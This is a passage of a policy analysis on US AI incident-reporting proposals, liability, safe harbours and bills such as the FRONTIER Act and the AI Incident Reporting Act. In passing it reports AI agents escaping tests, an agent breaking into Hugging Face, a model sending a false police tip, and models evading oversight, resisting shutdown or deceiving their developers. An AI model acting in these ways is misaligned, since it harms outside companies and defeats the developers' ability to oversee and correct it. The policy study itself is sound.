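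Some critics oppose any state-run clearinghouse. In *Defending Cyberspace* (2026), the Internet Governance Project warns that one would invite groupthink and capture by the companies involved, and give officials more insight into developers' proprietary algorithms and model weights. It prefers the established practice of reporting flaws directly to the maker under shared norms, and cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave its Mythos model directly to outside organisations. A decentralised system avoids creating one large store of unfixed flaws, but it offers no obvious way to merge duplicate reports of the same bug.

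Gold Eagle is weak evidence of whether developers would report their own models' misbehaviour, because it collects flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. A developer reporting that its AI agent broke into a company would be disclosing its own failure, which carries a quite different legal risk.

### Protection in return for auditing or documentation

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes regimes that reduce a company's penalty only if it audits itself and discloses and corrects the violations it finds. The reduction applies to the penalty for the violation itself, but a developer that waits for a journalist to find the violation faces the full penalty.

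The conditions also reward a company for searching for problems. For example, a regular audit might have found the false tip to the Philadelphia police sooner. But most control incidents and near misses break no rule that an AI regulator enforces, so there is no penalty to reduce. The approach would become more useful if Congress or the states first placed more legal duties on developers.

The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make AI developers immune from civil suits over errors their products make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them at work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the model, and a specification of how the model should behave. It would also have to explain the product's known limits to the professionals who use it. The immunity would not cover recklessness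 or wilful misconduct.

Suppose a radiologist uses an AI model that misses a tumour. If the developer had met the conditions for legal protection, the patient could not sue the developer, even with strong evidence of careless training. The patient could still sue the radiologist, who has a professional duty to check the model's output.

The developer earns this immunity mainly by publishing documents before anything goes wrong, and it does not have to report the missed tumour to anyone. The bill's closest equivalent to incident reporting is a duty to update the documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the model fails. This gives the developer a real incentive to publish such failures, since it could otherwise lose the immunity. But the developer could describe a weakness in reading scans without disclosing how many patients it had affected. The bill would also not cover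 most of the incidents of 2026, because no professional was using the model to serve a client.

| Proposal | What the company discloses | To whom | What it gets in return | Who could still act against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Hub | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | NIST | Confidentiality and possibly early access to data | Regulators and private plaintiffs |
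| AI information-sharing centre | Threats to AI systems | Government and other companies | Warnings from others, with CISA 2015 protection for indicators | Anyone suing over the underlying failure |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found by AI | Federal agencies and software makers | Help with checking and fixing flaws, with CISA 2015 protection for indicators | Anyone suing over the underlying failure |
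| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Violations found through systematic audits | The responsible authority | A smaller penalty or none | Private plaintiffs |
| RISE Act | Model documentation and known failures | The public and professional users | Immunity from civil suits over errors in professional use | Plaintiffs alleging recklessness or wilful misconduct |

### What the White House recommended in November

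In its first weeks, the White House task force mostly threatened AI companies. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At its first formal meeting, in October, the task force agreed to develop ways for AI developers to notify the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It also planned a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the Justice Department and the FTC.

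The task force met again on 12 November and recommended that federal agencies relax some enforcement after cyber incidents. News organisations disagreed about who would benefit.

Reuters, in the report carried by CNA, cited a statement from an administration spokesperson and described a discussion of ways to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, share details of vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treated AI developers separately, saying that Emil Michael, the task force's vice-chair, had reported progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

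Geller reports in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Cybersecurity Dive) that the task force was encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. This broader group could include small retailers as well as power companies.

Bloomberg presented the recommendation as an incentive for AI companies. Its source was an official who asked for anonymity because the meeting was closed to the public. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian account of the story, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents, and calls this a shift from the threats of October. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from a French technology site, goes further, describing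 leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

These readings lead to different results:

| Company seeking leniency | Reuters | Cybersecurity Dive | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| A power company that criminals hack using AI | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| An online clothes shop that criminals hack using AI | No | Yes | Unclear |
| An AI developer whose model weights criminals steal using AI | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
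| An AI developer whose own agent hacks another company | No | No | Possibly |
| An AI developer whose agent tries to hack another company and fails | No | No | Possibly |

The task force statement that Geller quotes best supports Cybersecurity Dive's account. It refers to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which describes organisations whose defences have failed against a new kind of attack. That could describe Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

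Uren (2026), in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks*, quotes more of the statement, dates it to 13 November, and also takes it to concern victims of AI-powered attacks. The task force said that "prior standards for taking regulatory action in response to cyber incidents may be outdated". It worried that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing", and suggested leniency for at least 12 months. The official in Bloomberg's story used nearly the same reasoning and gave the same period, so the stories almost certainly describe one recommendation. Reuters's story probably sounds narrower because it reported the options under discussion on the 12th, before the task force issued its statement.

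Bloomberg's account is still partly right. AI developers are attractive targets for hackers, and a developer that suffers an AI-powered attack would presumably qualify for leniency like any other victim. The task force also wanted voluntary reports of vulnerabilities, and a developer might argue that a flaw in its model counts as one. But the official's description of Michael's work on reporting protocols suggests that the task force was handling developers' own incidents separately. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese account of the same briefing, lists those protocols and the protection of critical infrastructure as separate topics at the meeting. LeMagIT seems to be mistaken in extending the leniency to the company behind the attacking model.

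The recommendation therefore may not cover an attack by a developer's own agent. Even for victims, it is closer to protecting a company's conduct than protecting its decision to report. Agencies would excuse defences that AI had made obsolete, and the quoted passages don't make this leniency depend on reporting the attack. A company that kept quiet until a customer found out could ask for the same treatment.

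Uren thinks leniency makes sense in the short term, because it would be perverse to punish a company for security that was adequate a year ago. But Uren would prefer a policy that also pushes companies to adapt, for example by giving them more freedom to experiment with AI in their defences.

### Lawsuits that federal leniency would not stop

The task force can advise agencies, but it has not given companies a right they could enforce in court. An agency might not follow the advice, or might follow it for a year and then stop. Federal agencies generally have five years to seek a civil penalty, so a company that reports an attack in December 2026 could still face a case over it in 2029. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson belongs to the task force and attended the November meeting, weeks after the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

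State regulators do not have to follow the advice, and New York's financial regulator has drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same change in the threat. On 21 May it told banks, insurers and other companies it licenses that the release of powerful AI models could call for "stronger defensive measures and increased vigilance". Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance “in a heightened cybersecurity environment”* (2026) explains that the guidance lists good practices that may go beyond the legal minimum. An insurer that kept last year's defences might therefore find federal regulators sympathetic but still have to explain to New York's regulator why it had not improved them. The New York regulator could not penalise the insurer simply for ignoring optional guidance, but could ask whether the insurer had properly reassessed its risks.

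California's compulsory security audits could also give regulators and plaintiffs evidence, whatever federal agencies decide. The Legal 500's *Is Your Cyber Risk Assessment Legally Compliant?* (2026) explains that these annual audits cover up to 18 areas of security. Each audit report must describe the gaps the auditor found and the company's plan for closing them. An executive must certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that the company completed the audit, and the company must keep the report for five years. The first reports are due in April 2028 from businesses with more than $100 million in revenue. Courts may use the 18 areas to decide what counts as reasonable security when consumers sue over a breach.

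Protection from private lawsuits is the larger gap. If criminals use AI to break into the online pharmacy from the earlier example, a federal regulator can decide not to fine the pharmacy but cannot waive the patients' claims against it. The pharmacy could argue in court that federal officials now consider older security standards outdated, but the patients could reply that a server without updates for five months was unsafe by any standard.

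Suppose that $30 million of the pharmacy's $100 million liability consists of federal penalties, and that agencies waive them only for companies that report. By the earlier formula, reporting would cost 0.8 × 70 + 10 = $66 million, still far more than the $26 million cost of silence. The federal share would have to exceed $80 million before the pharmacy preferred to report. If agencies also waived the penalties for silent companies, no federal share would be large enough to make the pharmacy report, just as abolishing liability for every company did not produce a report in the earlier example.

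Congress could go further than the task force by barring private plaintiffs and state regulators from using a report, as it did in CIRCIA, or by overriding state laws that restrict sharing, as it did in CISA 2015. States could also write protections into their own reporting laws. Until Congress or a state acts, an AI developer that reports its own agent's attack on another company has no general assurance that the victim cannot use the report in court.

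## The case for compulsory reporting with full liability

Opponents of legal protection think the victim of an AI incident should be able to use the developer's report. When a developer's agent breaks into another company, the developer knows things that company needs to repair its systems and recover its losses. They argue that the developer owes this information to the people its product has put at risk, so the government should require companies to disclose it and punish those that don't. American law already requires carmakers to report dangerous defects they discover to the federal road safety regulator, and they remain liable to anyone those defects injure.

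The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, has published several parts of this argument. On 24 August 2026, a month after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, LawAI co-hosted an event in response to a series of escapes by AI agents. Mackenzie Arnold, who runs its US law and policy work, said that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient", according to LawAI. Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, the ability to investigate serious incidents, and more visibility into how developers use models internally.

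The evidence was mixed at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had announced such failures in the preceding weeks, mostly when no law clearly required it. Later events support Arnold more strongly. Australia did not hear about the Medicare files until September, and Canada learned of the attempts on its archive from Transluce, not from a developer.

A duty to report would also stop companies from benefiting by letting others report first. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, blames "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem for the weakness of voluntary safeguards. In the earlier example of two developers with near misses, each was $10 million better off staying silent whatever the other did. An expected penalty of more than $10 million for staying silent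 would make both report without any legal protection, and each would end up $2 million better off than if neither had reported.

### Who pays for the harm

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and wipes the booking records of a delivery company, which loses $3 million. The delivery company has never bought anything from the developer. If the developer is liable, the delivery company can recover its money. If a statute gives the developer immunity for promptly reporting the incident, the report may help other companies avoid the same loss, but the delivery company has to bear its own, although it did nothing wrong and never agreed to give up its claim.

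In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI, Weil and Arnold (2025) consider the case for liability particularly strong when the victim is an outsider. A developer and its customers can agree in a contract who will pay if something goes wrong, but an outsider has no chance to negotiate. Weil and Arnold note that the comments express only their own views.

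Liability also gives developers a reason to spend money on preventing accidents. Suppose that better isolation for tests costs $1 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $30 million accident from 10% to 2%. The isolation prevents an expected $2.4 million of harm a year. A developer that has to pay for accidents therefore saves money by buying it, but immunity would remove that saving because other people would bear the losses.

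Insurance can spread these costs and make sure money is available for victims. An insurer also has reason to study a developer's precautions and charge careful developers less. But Weil and Arnold point out that a company has no reason to insure against harming others if it does not expect to be liable. Requiring it to buy insurance would not solve the problem because, without liability, premiums would not reflect the harm its models cause.

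They object to safe harbours mainly because legislators would have to decide too early which precautions are enough. They call this "a risky strategy" while the size of AI risks and the effectiveness of precautions are both uncertain. If Congress had given immunity in 2025 to every developer that published a safety plan and hired an outside evaluator, a developer that had done both would have had much less reason to isolate its tests better as well. Under ordinary liability, a court judges the precautions after an accident, when it has more facts, and the damages grow with the harm.

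Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon price. Decades of reasonably clear climate science did not persuade fossil fuel companies to cut emissions, because the companies did not have to pay for the damage. Similarly, incident reports might make a danger widely known without giving the developer enough reason to remove it. A government can tax carbon because it can measure emissions, but it cannot measure the risk from an AI model in advance. Weil and Arnold therefore want developers to pay after harm occurs.

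Much of this liability already exists. According to an essay in Lawfare, tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, applies to AI developers by default, although legislators can change it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so a developer cannot excuse a weak safeguard just by showing that its rivals' are equally weak. Khan argues that the other duties in OpenAI's proposals depend on liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, to give them consequences. Khan adds that OpenAI has stated this liability only as a principle, not as a workable standard.

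A developer cannot pay more in damages than its assets and insurance allow, so a large enough catastrophe would leave victims uncompensated, and the prospect of even greater harm would not make the developer more careful. Weil and Arnold accept that there may be a case for limiting liability in fields such as healthcare, where patients often suffer injuries even when everyone has taken proper care. California has also moved away from relying on new liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill that focused on liability and then signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency.

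### What a lawsuit can uncover

To win a negligence claim, the delivery company has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts consider how foreseeable the harm was, how serious it could have been and how costly the safeguards were, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. Evidence that another agent had tried to escape from the same test two months earlier would help the delivery company a great deal.

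A developer chooses what to write on a government form, but if it is sued, the plaintiff's lawyers can use discovery to request records of events it never reported and question its engineers under oath. These lawyers often earn a fee only if they win, so they have a strong incentive to find what the developer left out. If the case goes to trial, regulators and other developers can also learn from the evidence.

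If the law kept the developer's reports out of court, the delivery company's lawyers could still seek the developer's logs in discovery, but they would have to know what to look for. If the only account of the earlier escape were in a confidential report, they might never learn of it. The compensation argument therefore applies to protecting reports as well as conduct, but less strongly, because a victim with other evidence can still win.

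Weil and Arnold object to legal protection for the reported conduct. Arnold's published statement from August does not address whether plaintiffs should be able to use compulsory reports as evidence. A legislator could therefore accept both positions and still vote to keep the reports out of court.

Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to gather facts. They usually begin only after someone has suffered harm and suspects the developer, so they seldom reveal near misses. The parties may settle before trial, as Google and its shareholders did over the Google+ bug. The prospect of discovery also leads many lawyers to discourage written accounts.

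### The bills before Congress

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require AI developers to report incidents, and the current ones will expire on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so new versions may go further. The existing bills differ sharply in how they treat a company that reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no co-sponsors. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would have the Commerce Department choose which models and developers to cover. A developer would have to report to the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The department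 would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs if the event posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days to inform them of other reports.

Developers would have to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or enter systems without authorisation, as well as attempts to steal its weights. They would also have to report dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. A near miss would count if it could have posed a serious risk to public safety or national security and only luck or an outsider had prevented the harm. The near-miss clause would not apply if the developer's own safeguards had worked, but the model's attempt might still be reportable.

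Moran's bill backs the duty to report with fines of up to $2 million a day, but it also keeps the report out of discovery and out of court, much as CIRCIA does. Federal, state and local governments could use the information to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, but not otherwise to regulate or penalise the developer. The developer would remain liable if a plaintiff proved the case with independent evidence.

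The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to compulsory reporting with full liability. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. It would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Its four kinds of incident resemble those in California's law, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of them do not require any harm. A theft of model weights would count, for example, even if nobody had misused them.

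The Commerce Department would have to restrict these reports to staff who need them, but the bill does not stop a plaintiff from seeking a report or a regulator from acting on one. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. States could also keep enforcing general laws that do not single out AI developers, so plaintiffs could still bring ordinary negligence claims.

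The bill does give immunity to verifiers, the licensed organisations that would check the largest developers' safety practices. If a verifier carelessly approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, the victims could sue the developer but not the verifier, unless the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The immunity might persuade more organisations to become verifiers, but it would give them less reason to check carefully.

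| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 7 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |
| Can a plaintiff use the report against the developer? | No | No express bar |
| Can a regulator use it against the developer? | Only to enforce the reporting duty | No express bar |
| Who can check for unreported incidents? | Commerce Department, through inspections and subpoenas | Outside auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest developers |
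| Protection for whistleblowers | None | None |

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override state laws on incident reporting, including California's and New York's. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had similar wording. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and that Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

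The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released it on the same day as Trahan's summary. The act would require incident reports, impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) adds that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the attack on the delivery company.

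How much that helps victims depends partly on whether the final text requires them to prove negligence. Under strict liability, which courts apply to some dangerous activities such as using dynamite, a victim does not have to show that the defendant was careless. The delivery company would need to prove only that the developer's agent had caused its loss, and its own logs might be enough for that. It would then need the developer's report less, so a law that kept the report out of court would do less harm to its case.

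Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, according to Transformer. A developer that needed approval to sell a model would risk more than a fine by hiding an incident. But the requirement would not cover a model used only internally, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators have also discussed a duty of care for AI companies, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

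### Undetected silence and narrow definitions

The main objection to a duty to report is that a regulator cannot punish a failure to report that it does not detect. In the earlier example of a $100 million liability with no protection for the report, the FRONTIER Act would add a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of silence. If the incident has a 20% chance of coming to light, reporting costs the company less than silence only if it expects at least 340 days of penalties. If the chance is 5%, the company must expect at least 1,690 days of penalties, or more than four and a half years.

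Moran's bill would need much smaller penalties if its protection for the report cut the chance of liability to 10%. The company would then report without any penalty if the incident had a 20% chance of coming to light, but it would take 145 days of penalties to make it report if the chance was 5%. These figures assume the maximum fine every day, so the real thresholds would probably be higher under both bills.

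A company may also decide that an event does not meet the definition of an incident. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced in July with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But the bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, and OpenAI had not released the model, so the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the breach. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed it.

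Other definitions have gaps too. The Great American AI Act draft left out models that deceive their developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act includes deception but does not define "loss of control", so Anthropic could reasonably have argued that it never lost control of a model that sent one false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025) that sweeping reporting requirements could burden developers and produce little useful information. He would prefer to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons such as biological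 ones, but keep reports of near misses voluntary.

Thierer also warned that reports could lead to lawsuits, which would make a reporting law harder to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that taking part in a reporting system reduces this risk, because a company can show a court that it learned from incidents and made improvements. But the reports would hurt a company's case if it had reported a near miss and then changed nothing.

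Deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident also give the company a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found most of its 2026 cases by searching old transcripts. Under a strict duty with full liability, each case found this way could start a deadline, lead to a fine and give a plaintiff evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise against searching.

### Whistleblowers, inspectors and heavier penalties

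Supporters of a duty to report reply that the government can make silence riskier instead of making reports safer. Employees, for example, may know about an incident that their company has decided to hide. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from dismissing an employee who did so. The Great American AI Act draft included protection for whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, and Obernolte and Lieu have included support for AI whistleblowers in a separate package of proposals.

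Inspection does not depend on an employee taking that risk. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department examine records and compel witnesses to testify. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to have annual outside audits, and the very largest to also have a licensed verifier assess them at least every six months. Large developers would also have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

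Inspection is more practical for AI than for most industries because there are few leading developers. Khan counts roughly five, far fewer than the organisations CIRCIA would cover. Khan thinks that with so few companies, government assessors could be faster and more independent than private ones if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with new models. The Institute for Law & AI's essay on automated compliance warns that many agencies lack such resources and that companies commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data. It suggests that AI tools could eventually make compliance much cheaper and help companies prepare the reports.

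Evaluators who work inside a company could notice incidents as they happen. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement with six METR staff. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announces agreements with four organisations, which can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

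These arrangements are voluntary, so a developer with more to hide can decline. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, therefore wants a law requiring independent monitors at every company. The SAFE AI Act outline would place government evaluators inside developers, according to Transformer. Amodei now supports legislation too, and included embedded evaluators in an outline on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

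Better detection would make the fines far more effective. If evaluators raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 50% in the example above, the FRONTIER Act's penalties would need to run for 70 days, instead of 1,690, before reporting became cheaper than not reporting. But an evaluator's notes might become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer with full liability would therefore have a reason to limit what its evaluators saw, so a law would have to guarantee their access.

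Some legislators would also put executives at personal risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed federal charters that would require AI company executives to certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. An executive might refuse to sign a false statement even if concealment would save the company money. But perjury requires a knowing lie, so the threat would have little effect on an executive whose staff had never searched the logs.

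## The case for compulsory reports that cannot be used against the reporter

A heavy penalty can make a company file a report but gives it little reason to be candid. If every sentence could become evidence, the company's lawyers will keep the account short. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to combine a duty to report with protection for the report. Developers would have to report serious incidents and could report near misses voluntarily. Nobody could use either kind of report against the company that filed it, but the company would remain liable for the failure itself.

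Suppose an AI agent tries to leave a test environment in March and fails, and the developer reports this near miss. In May another agent escapes from the same environment, wipes the delivery company's booking records and does $3 million of damage, which the developer has to report. The delivery company cannot show a court either report, but it can still rely on its own server logs and use discovery to ask for the developer's logs from both months.

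Neither a duty to report nor legal protection for those who report seems to be enough alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance with some compulsory reporting rules, such as those on adverse reactions to vaccines. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) points out that voluntary systems can miss many events even when they offer liability protection.

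Some proposals from outside the United States combine compulsory reporting with legal protection for those who report. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends compulsory reports of high-risk incidents in India's telecoms industry, with liability protection for those who report in good faith. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) would extend the EU AI Act's reporting duty to all kinds of incidents and add a safe harbour. In the United States, Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closest to fully combining the two.

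### What other industries do

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) is the most systematic study of the design choices. It develops a framework with seven dimensions from a review of research on incident reporting, and uses it to classify reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The table lists the dimensions and, for each, the probable design of a combined system for AI.

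| Dimension | Options | Serious incidents | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Both | Learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, governments and others | Developers, to a government agency | Anyone, to an agency that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Any severe type | Any type |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mainly harm | Near miss |
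| Enforcement | Compulsory or voluntary | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential or anonymous |
| What happens next | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigation and warnings | Information sharing |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account. A company is unlikely to volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest a government with both goals may need more than one system. Supporters of the combined approach would use the reports for learning and leave accountability to lawsuits and ordinary investigations.

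The study supports this structure better than it supports any particular legal protection. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery. But these were individual doctors predicting their own behavior, and a company may behave differently. Wei and Heim leave policymakers to decide whether plaintiffs should be able to obtain reports about AI. They also did not compare the costs and benefits of reporting systems with those of other policies.

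*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2024) proposes a similar structure, based on a comparison of reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed many incidents, and US states adopted a common list of reportable medical errors in such different ways that researchers struggled to combine the data. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend three channels under one federal standard: compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports of events that companies are not required to report, and reports from the public. Their recommendations do not include legal protection for the reports.

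Such protection would be unusual for compulsory reports. Gailmard and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems, nearly all of them American government schemes. Drug manufacturers must report side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the liability shield listed in the comparison covers healthcare providers who report voluntarily. California's data breach law requires reports and offers no shield. CIRCIA will be the main exception once its reporting requirements take effect.

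*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests an approach like European aviation's for the EU AI Act, but the precedent is weaker than it appears. The aviation regulation defines a reporter as a natural person, so its protections mainly help pilots, mechanics and other staff, whereas an AI law would have to protect the developer itself.

### Which incidents a company must report

Gailmard and colleagues would begin with a duty to report only severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and widen it later if necessary. They fear that a broader duty would overwhelm an agency with trivial reports. Experience in healthcare supports this concern. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At that rate, an agency expecting 50 reports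 of harm a year could receive 15,000 reports of near misses.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dixon and Frase argued in 2025 for a broader reporting duty that would cover all incidents, however minor, and near misses. Harms that look insignificant one at a time can be severe in total. For example, if a chatbot gives a million people slightly wrong advice about a medicine, each case might fall below a severity threshold.

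The threshold could also depend on how bad an event might have been. An agent that nearly shuts down a power station matters more than one that deletes a spreadsheet. Moran's bill partly takes this approach in its clause on near misses. But companies can dispute potential harm more easily than actual harm.

Vague or badly drafted reporting duties make evasion easier. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that responded to unclear federal requirements by denying that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems the regulator had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, so companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

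Giving compulsory and voluntary reports the same protection would reduce the incentive to argue about whether an event meets the threshold for compulsory reporting. Developers unsure whether an event was an incident or a near miss could report it without worrying that the wrong label would allow the report to be used against them in court.

### Who receives the report

In the industries that Wei and Heim studied, compulsory reports usually go to regulators, while agencies that cannot punish anyone, such as NASA in aviation, tend to run the voluntary systems. Companies may trust these agencies more than regulators. The agencies may also be more eager to receive reports, because a regulator can worry that a long list of incidents will make its supervision look poor.

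The White House task force designing the American reporting process has not clearly separated the two roles. Its head, Jay Clayton, has said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported, and the FTC's chair is a member of the task force.

In Europe, the AI Office both receives reports and supervises developers. OpenAI still told it about the Hugging Face breach, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. So a developer will sometimes report to a body with enforcement powers, although OpenAI also disclosed the breach publicly and could not have expected to keep it from regulators.

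Some agency has to punish companies that do not report. If the reports go to a body that is not a regulator, that body could give the enforcer only the date of each report and the type of incident. The enforcer could then check that a developer had met its deadline without reading the developer's account. The body receiving reports would also need to be able to warn the people who could stop an ongoing incident, such as an AI agent that was still inside a hospital's network.

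Dixon and Frase want a separate agency to investigate major AI incidents, partly modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes but cannot penalise airlines. The NTSB is also a precedent for keeping only part of an investigation out of lawsuits. Federal law keeps the board's accident reports, including its conclusions about the cause, out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can use the factual reports its investigators write.

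A single place to send reports would make reporting easier. Wei and Heim note that 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes reports of pollution, suspicious activity at sea and rail accidents, and sends each to the right agency. A similar centre for AI would need a rule that a report keeps its legal protection when it is passed to another agency.

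### How a company could lose protection

Gailmard and colleagues would protect companies from punitive enforcement if they report promptly and transparently, unless they were wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. This goes further than protecting the report, because a regulator would give up penalties for the failure itself. A court or agency would also have to decide what "promptly" and "transparently" mean.

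A strict deadline is easy to apply but can discourage late reports. If all protection ends after 72 hours, a developer that discovers an incident late has little reason to report it on the fourth day. A fine that grows with the delay would preserve some incentive to report. Aviation uses a firmer limit for individuals. Pilots who report a mistake to NASA can avoid an FAA penalty only if they file within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, among other conditions.

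Early reports will often be incomplete because the developer is still investigating. Moran's bill allows for this by providing for an initial report and later supplements, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. A developer should keep its protection if it makes an honest mistake on the third day and corrects it on the tenth, but not if it knowingly omits a second victim.

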